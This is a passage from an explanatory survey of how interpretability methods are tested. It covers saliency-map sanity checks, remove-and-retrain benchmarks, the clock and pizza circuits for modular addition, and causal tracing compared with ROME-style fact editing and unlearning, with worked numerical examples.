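An explanation can pass the test even if it leaves out active parts of the network. In the earlier example, three units output 3x + 2, x and -x, and the claim is that only the first one matters. On an input of 1, the first unit outputs 5. If the researcher takes the other two units' values from the same random input, say 4, the total is 5 + 4 - 4 = 5. The claim passes on every input because the two supposedly irrelevant units are active but cancel each other. Taking their values from different inputs, such as 4 and 2, gives 5 + 4 - 2 = 7 and exposes the error.

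A vague explanation can pass even more easily. One in which every component matters and depends on the exact input leaves no activations to exchange, so the loss can't change. So the score means little unless we know how many activations the researcher could replace under the explanation. It also covers only the inputs tested, and because it is an average, it may not reveal a mechanism that matters on only a few of them.

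The tests also need checking. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests: it must preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour must be localized in it, and it must have no unnecessary parts. The study applies these tests to six published circuits, including synthetic ones built into a model by hand. If a test rejected a synthetic circuit, the test would probably be at fault.

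### Controls with nothing to find

Another check is to apply a method where it should find nothing. The random scores in the benchmark are one such control. Goworek and colleagues ran another by shuffling the weights they gave to a language model, and Geiger and colleagues ran a third by searching untrained networks for variables.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of test to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. Some maps did, but those from some widely used methods stayed much the same.

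A map can highlight the object in an image even when the network has learned nothing. One method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the last two belong to the object. If a random network gives gradients of 0.3, -0.8, 0.5 and -0.6, the map is 0, 0, 0.5 and -0.6. Only the object's pixels are nonzero in the map, because the background pixels have a value of zero and multiplying them by any gradient gives zero.

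Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Features from random transformers received about the same automated interpretability ratings as features from trained ones. Text has a lot of structure, and a random network passes some of it on, so a feature that responds only to commas could appear in either kind of network. A readable feature is therefore not enough to show that a model learned something, though this doesn't mean that the features of trained models are meaningless.

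Passing such a control shows only that the result depends on the trained weights. The method can still give a wrong description of them.

### Deleting inputs and retraining

Retraining can also help grade explanations. A simple way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier fails. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They delete the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the important ones, the new network should do badly.

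Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this result on three datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025). They used a four-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two networks with roughly 4 to 9 million parameters for photographs. The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels deleted, so a lower number is supposed to mean a better explanation.

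| How the method ranks pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 89.3% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| No pixels deleted | 99.0% | 94.4% | 80.9% |

Deleting the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest barely affected digit recognition, which is even more surprising than the top-left result.

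Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to the signs of the scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the correct class, and ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain. Suppose 40 of every 100 pictures with wheels show cars and 60 show trucks. If wheels are evidence for trucks and against cars, ROAR deletes the wheels from the truck pictures and leaves them in the car pictures. Every picture that still has wheels then shows a car, so the deletion has given the new network a perfect clue that wasn't in the original pictures.

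A pixel that raises the logit of the right class can still get a negative score. If two classes start with equal logits and a pixel adds 1 to the right class's logit and 2 to the other's, the probability of the right class falls from 50% to 27%.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird and the researcher paints them grey, the grey area still has the shape of a bird. Rong and colleagues proposed replacement values that make the deleted region harder to see. Cai and colleagues object that many explanation methods define a pixel's importance relative to a particular blank value, so using a different replacement value tests something other than what the method measured.

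Cai and colleagues' solution is to keep the top-ranked pixels and delete the rest. With 10% kept, integrated gradients gave 99.0%, 83.9% and 72.0% on the three datasets, well above the table's figures for random selection. Hooker and colleagues had considered this version and found that it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed methods that keep the signs of their scores with methods that discard them.

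Keeping pixels doesn't prevent leaks, however. An explanation could always rank the first pixel highest for images of a 0, the second for images of a 1, and so on. A new network could then learn the class from the position of the kept pixel, and the explanation would score very well without identifying anything useful. Cai and colleagues also support their version partly by noting that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory leads them to expect. This is weak support, because the test is meant to find out which method is best.

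Both versions have a deeper problem. Suppose every image contains two copies of the same clue and the original network uses only the left one. A correct explanation of that network marks only the left copy. After a researcher deletes it, a new network learns to use the right copy and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score. An explanation that marked both copies would score better, although it would be wrong about the original network. Retraining is therefore a more direct measure of how much information about the label remains in the data than of what the original network used.

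Fine-tuning keeps the test closer to the original network and takes less computation than full retraining. In the version that takes the least, Cai and colleagues freeze everything except the final classification layer and train that layer on altered images. The frozen layers can't learn to extract new features, though the final layer can still learn to use any they already extract. Training uses a tenth of the data and a tenth as many passes through it, so it takes about a hundredth of the computation. Accuracy is much lower, but integrated gradients still came first on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it gave 31.6%, compared with 19.1% for random pixels.

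The version that needs less compute also makes it practical to test larger networks. On Swin-T, an image transformer with about 28 million parameters, integrated gradients unexpectedly did little better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the path over which the method averages gradients. For the function (a - b)², a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps a and b equal, so both gradients are zero along the path. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path makes a and b unequal, and in Swin-T adding noise restored much of the method's performance.

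## Two computations studied in several ways

Researchers have studied addition modulo a prime and factual recall in language models with enough different methods to compare the results directly. Small networks trained on modular addition learn an algorithm that people can write down. In the work on factual recall, researchers used the apparent location of a fact to decide which weights to edit.

### Adding numbers on a circle

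Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37 instead of 150. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and, based on its published dimensions, about 227,000 parameters. The network soon memorized the training sums but took about 10,000 passes through them to learn to solve the rest, a delay that researchers call grokking.

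The algorithm places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

angle of a = 360° × k × a / 113

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and ignoring full turns has the same effect as subtracting multiples of 113. At k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Their sum is 210.3°, the angle of 37.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it has to multiply:

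cos(x + y) = cos x cos y - sin x sin y

For 100 and 50, this gives (-0.77 × 0.34) - (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ -0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar formula gives the sine. The output weights then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 37, is at an angle of zero from the sum, so it scores 1.

One frequency isn't enough to single out the right answer, 37, because some wrong answers are very close to it on the circle. At k = 14, the number 45 is only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, 45 is 172° from 37 and scores -0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

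Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by rewriting the embedding matrix as a sum of waves across the 113 numbers, a step called a Fourier transform. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size.

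The researchers needed activations as well as weights to find out what the neurons output along those directions. The predicted sine or cosine of the summed angles explained 93% to 98% of the variation in it along each direction. The network had so few possible inputs that the researchers could check all of them, which is impossible for a language model.

This kind of reading depends on choosing the right waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and, using waves suited to multiplication, found only a few frequencies in its embedding. Earlier analyses of multiplication had found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. Waves can be matched to multiplication because every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so adding exponents multiplies the numbers. Modulo 7, for example,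 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5.

### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing or replacing parts of the addition network's activations and logits.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
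| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network without the ten directions did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. The ablations therefore indicate that this network uses the same five frequencies found in its weights.

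The same tests, run during training, showed that the algorithm developed before the network succeeded on new sums. It began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the loss on new sums dropped suddenly only after about 9,400. Retraining also showed that the networks did not grok without some form of regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested whether other networks learn the same algorithm, which the paper calls the clock. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from the two inputs. Others had fixed attention that gave every position the same weight, and these networks learned a different algorithm, the pizza.

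The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 6. The pair 10 and 10 also adds up to 8 on the clock, but its midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs with a sum of 8 have midpoints on this same line through the centre. The network has to identify the line and treat its two ends alike. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

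The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza's logits therefore have an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

Here c is a possible answer and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. On the clock face, w is 30°, so the factor is 0.87 for 3 and 5 but 0 for 1 and 7.

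Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the embeddings of a network with fixed attention. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

They also measured how similarly small changes to the two input embeddings affect a logit. The effects should be the same for a pizza but generally not for a clock. The similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

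The researchers then trained networks with different mixtures of fixed and learned attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock required a larger share of learned attention. But these results cover only networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings could form lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out which algorithms those networks used.

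The weights and ablations give a detailed account of one network, but retraining shows that the task doesn't require that solution. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in other networks they trained, so the account wasn't limited to one random initialization. Changing the attention mechanism revealed a different solution, which repeating the original setup might not have produced.

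### Whether they are really different algorithms

Whether clocks and pizzas count as different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

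A prime modulus has no smaller factors to give such remainders, but each frequency can still narrow the choice to numbers close together on its circle. In the earlier sum, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 37 from 45, but frequency 35 separates them. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They accept that networks may carry out this general method with different circuits.

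Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits are also essentially the same. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined their values before the ReLU. In both a clock network and a pizza network from the original study, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the values formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together, the values instead formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, which shows that the analysis can detect a different arrangement.

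However, their own tests still show some differences between networks with fixed and learned attention. They compared hundreds of networks using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two types was only about 0.03 for the inputs to which neurons responded most strongly, but 0.78 for the gradient similarity that Zhong and colleagues had measured. Some networks of the two types still overlapped in gradient similarity. They also found that learned attention lets a few neurons receive a product of the inputs before the ReLU.

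The evidence fits a difference of degree better than two completely separate algorithms. Zhong and colleagues had suggested that some networks combine the two. For the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the clock formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits, so its output was close to a clock's. But their neuron replacements tested values after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to cos x + cos y also creates terms containing cos x cos y. The replacements therefore cannot show whether attention or the ReLU did most of the multiplication.

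Researchers had a similar dispute over other operations, such as combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' account to these operations. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers found a different algorithm in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions. Disagreement about an algorithm can therefore come from the analysis as well as from differences between networks.

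### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Factual recall in a language model has no short formula to check findings against. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". They then replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

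Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored an early activation while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so the information in those layers had to pass through later MLP layers. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. Using noise may exaggerate this result, since Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP peak nearly disappeared when they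 replaced tokens instead.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing a middle layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. The neuron activations form a key k, and the matrix W returns a value, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher does the following:

1. Run texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key k*.
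2. Use gradient descent to find an output, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about the subject.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v* - Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common among those keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*.

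For example, suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If k* is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1), the new W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it maps another key, (0.6, 0.8), to (0, 1.4) instead of to itself. An edit can therefore alter other facts whose keys overlap with the edited key.

On 10,000 test cases in GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning a single layer did so 99.6% of the time, so changing the answer is, by itself, weak evidence about where the model stored the fact. Meng and colleagues put more weight on their finding that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts while leaving answers about other subjects mostly unchanged. But a successful edit at one traced layer doesn't show that editing other layers would fail.

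### Tracing barely predicts the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and then tried separate edits at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by

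rewrite score = (new probability - old probability) / (1 - old probability)

where both probabilities are for the false answer that the edit should produce. Raising this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, gives a score of 0.5.

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was -0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if edits work best where the model stores a fact. Tracing also located many facts in layers outside the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit, but editing within that range still worked for those facts.

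The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and changed the goal of the edit. Some versions aimed to erase the right answer, strengthen it, or restore the answer the model gave after noise. In another, called fact forcing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matches the tracing procedure. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at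 most 3.2 percentage points, and its clearest contribution was in fact forcing. The result is therefore not just due to ROME's high scores, though it covers only simple facts and two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

### A wrong location or a different question

One explanation for the mismatch is that tracing doesn't reliably find where a model stores a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. If the model stores the fact in a fixed place, some of these results must be wrong. Alternatively, the model may use different layers for different wordings, in which case a single trace can't identify the best layer for changing the fact in general.

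Hase and colleagues favour another explanation, that tracing finds activations that carry information about the fact during a run, while editing tests where new weights can change the output. Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 0 to the logit of "Seattle" and nothing to that of "Paris". Tracing correctly identifies the middle layer as the source of "Seattle". But editing any one of the three layers to add 5 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris".

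Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer stores a fact would help little in deciding where to write a new one. Makelov and colleagues' work on subspace patching gives another reason for caution, because it showed that an edit can work through a direction the model doesn't normally use for the fact.

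The two explanations are compatible, since tracing may give an unstable location, and an edit may not need to target the correct location even when tracing finds it. The mismatch means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, but it doesn't show that middle MLP layers play no part in recall.

The location could matter more when the aim is to remove a fact. In the three-layer example, another layer could subtract 4 from the logit of "Seattle", but the middle layer would still contain the answer, and further training might make the model output it again.

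### Does location help in newer work?

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations are for average patterns across layers, so a high value does not contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

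*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3. Editing traced layers succeeded 95.2% of the time, and always editing the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time. On a stricter test of whether edits carry over to related questions, the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9. But the traced layers did slightly worse on the corresponding test of whether edits leave other knowledge unchanged, scoring 17.4 against 19.8. The last layers may also be a weak baseline, since GPT-J's last layer was the only one where ROME often failed.

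Researchers who find similar tracing peaks may still edit different layers. *Moir* (2026) traced factual recall to layers 2 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and used tracing to select six neighbouring layers to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a study of removing knowledge, also found an early peak at the subject's last token in Llama-3.1. But editing the lowest layers badly damaged the model's general abilities, so the study edited middle layers, where tracing peaked at the last token of the prompt.

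*Where Identity Lives* (2026) gives the clearest support for using location to choose which layers to update. It tried to remove knowledge of particular people from LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images and text. Updating the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects removed much of this knowledge while preserving most of the rest. Updating middle-ranked MLP layers removed too little, and updating the lowest-ranked or randomly chosen layers removed it only by damaging other knowledge. Because random layers did worse, the benefit probably did not come simply from updating fewer layers. But updating attention layers removed almost nothing, although they also had a strong tracing peak. Tracing therefore helped to choose among MLP layers, but the size of the effect alone was not a reliable guide to which layers to update.

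How much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with other knowledge may matter as much as where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. Models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest achieved a better balance between forgetting and retaining with all three algorithms. The overlapping keys in the small ROME example show one way that changing some knowledge can damage other knowledge.

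A location found before training may also become outdated as the weights change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) studies this problem and reports that gradient-based methods better identify some of the components that will matter after the update. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats location as only one consideration in choosing which parameters to update and examines whether that choice should change during unlearning.

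All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one locating method against another shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the right parameters, separately from whether the model stops giving the answer.
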